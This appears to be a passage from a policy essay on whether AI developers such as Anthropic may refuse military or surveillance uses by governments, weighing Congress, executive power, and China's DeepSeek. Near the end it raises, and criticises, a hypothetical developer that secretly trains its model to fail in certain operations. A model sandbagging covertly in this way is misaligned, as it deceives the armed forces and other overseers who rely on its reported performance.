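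People who favour separation worry that AI could let a government act without needing anyone's cooperation. A president who wanted to spy on his opponents, or stay in office after losing an election, has always needed thousands of analysts, officers and clerks, some of whom would refuse or talk to reporters. A model that did their work and accepted every order would remove that obstacle, and a developer's right to refuse might be one of the few obstacles left.

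Courts and laws are supposed to prevent such abuse, but the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is legal, often in secret. The law may also permit too much. In April a senator read out an AI chief executive's warning that some AI surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" (Congressional Record, 2026).

One reply to both worries is that Congress should set the limits. Its members are elected, its laws are public, and a statute would apply equally to every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and Anthropic's objection to surveillance would be much weaker if the law changed. I find this the most convincing long-term answer.

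This leaves open what a developer should do until Congress acts. Nine months after the Anthropic dispute, Congress has passed none of these bills, and the president can veto any that pass. Meanwhile, new models arrive every few months, and either the developer's rules or the Pentagon's will apply to them. Since Congress has yet to vote on the question, leaving everything to the Pentagon is not obviously the more democratic choice.

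Defenders of refusal add that a company that declines to sell is not governing, because the government keeps all its legal powers and its money, and can buy elsewhere. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money would make the Pentagon less dependent on the developers' data centres, though not on their models. The request is part of a spending package that now looks unlikely to pass.

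This defence applies only if the government has other suppliers and the developer refuses openly. A developer that accepted the contract and secretly trained its model to fail in certain operations would exercise power over the armed forces without their knowledge. Anthropic, by contrast, told the Pentagon its limits.

The argument is different in China, where voters do not choose the national government and the legislature does not independently check the Communist Party. If DeepSeek could refuse the PLA, it would not be overruling an elected government. But no Chinese court or legislature could protect a right to refuse against the party's wishes, so DeepSeek would have that right only as long as senior officials allowed it.
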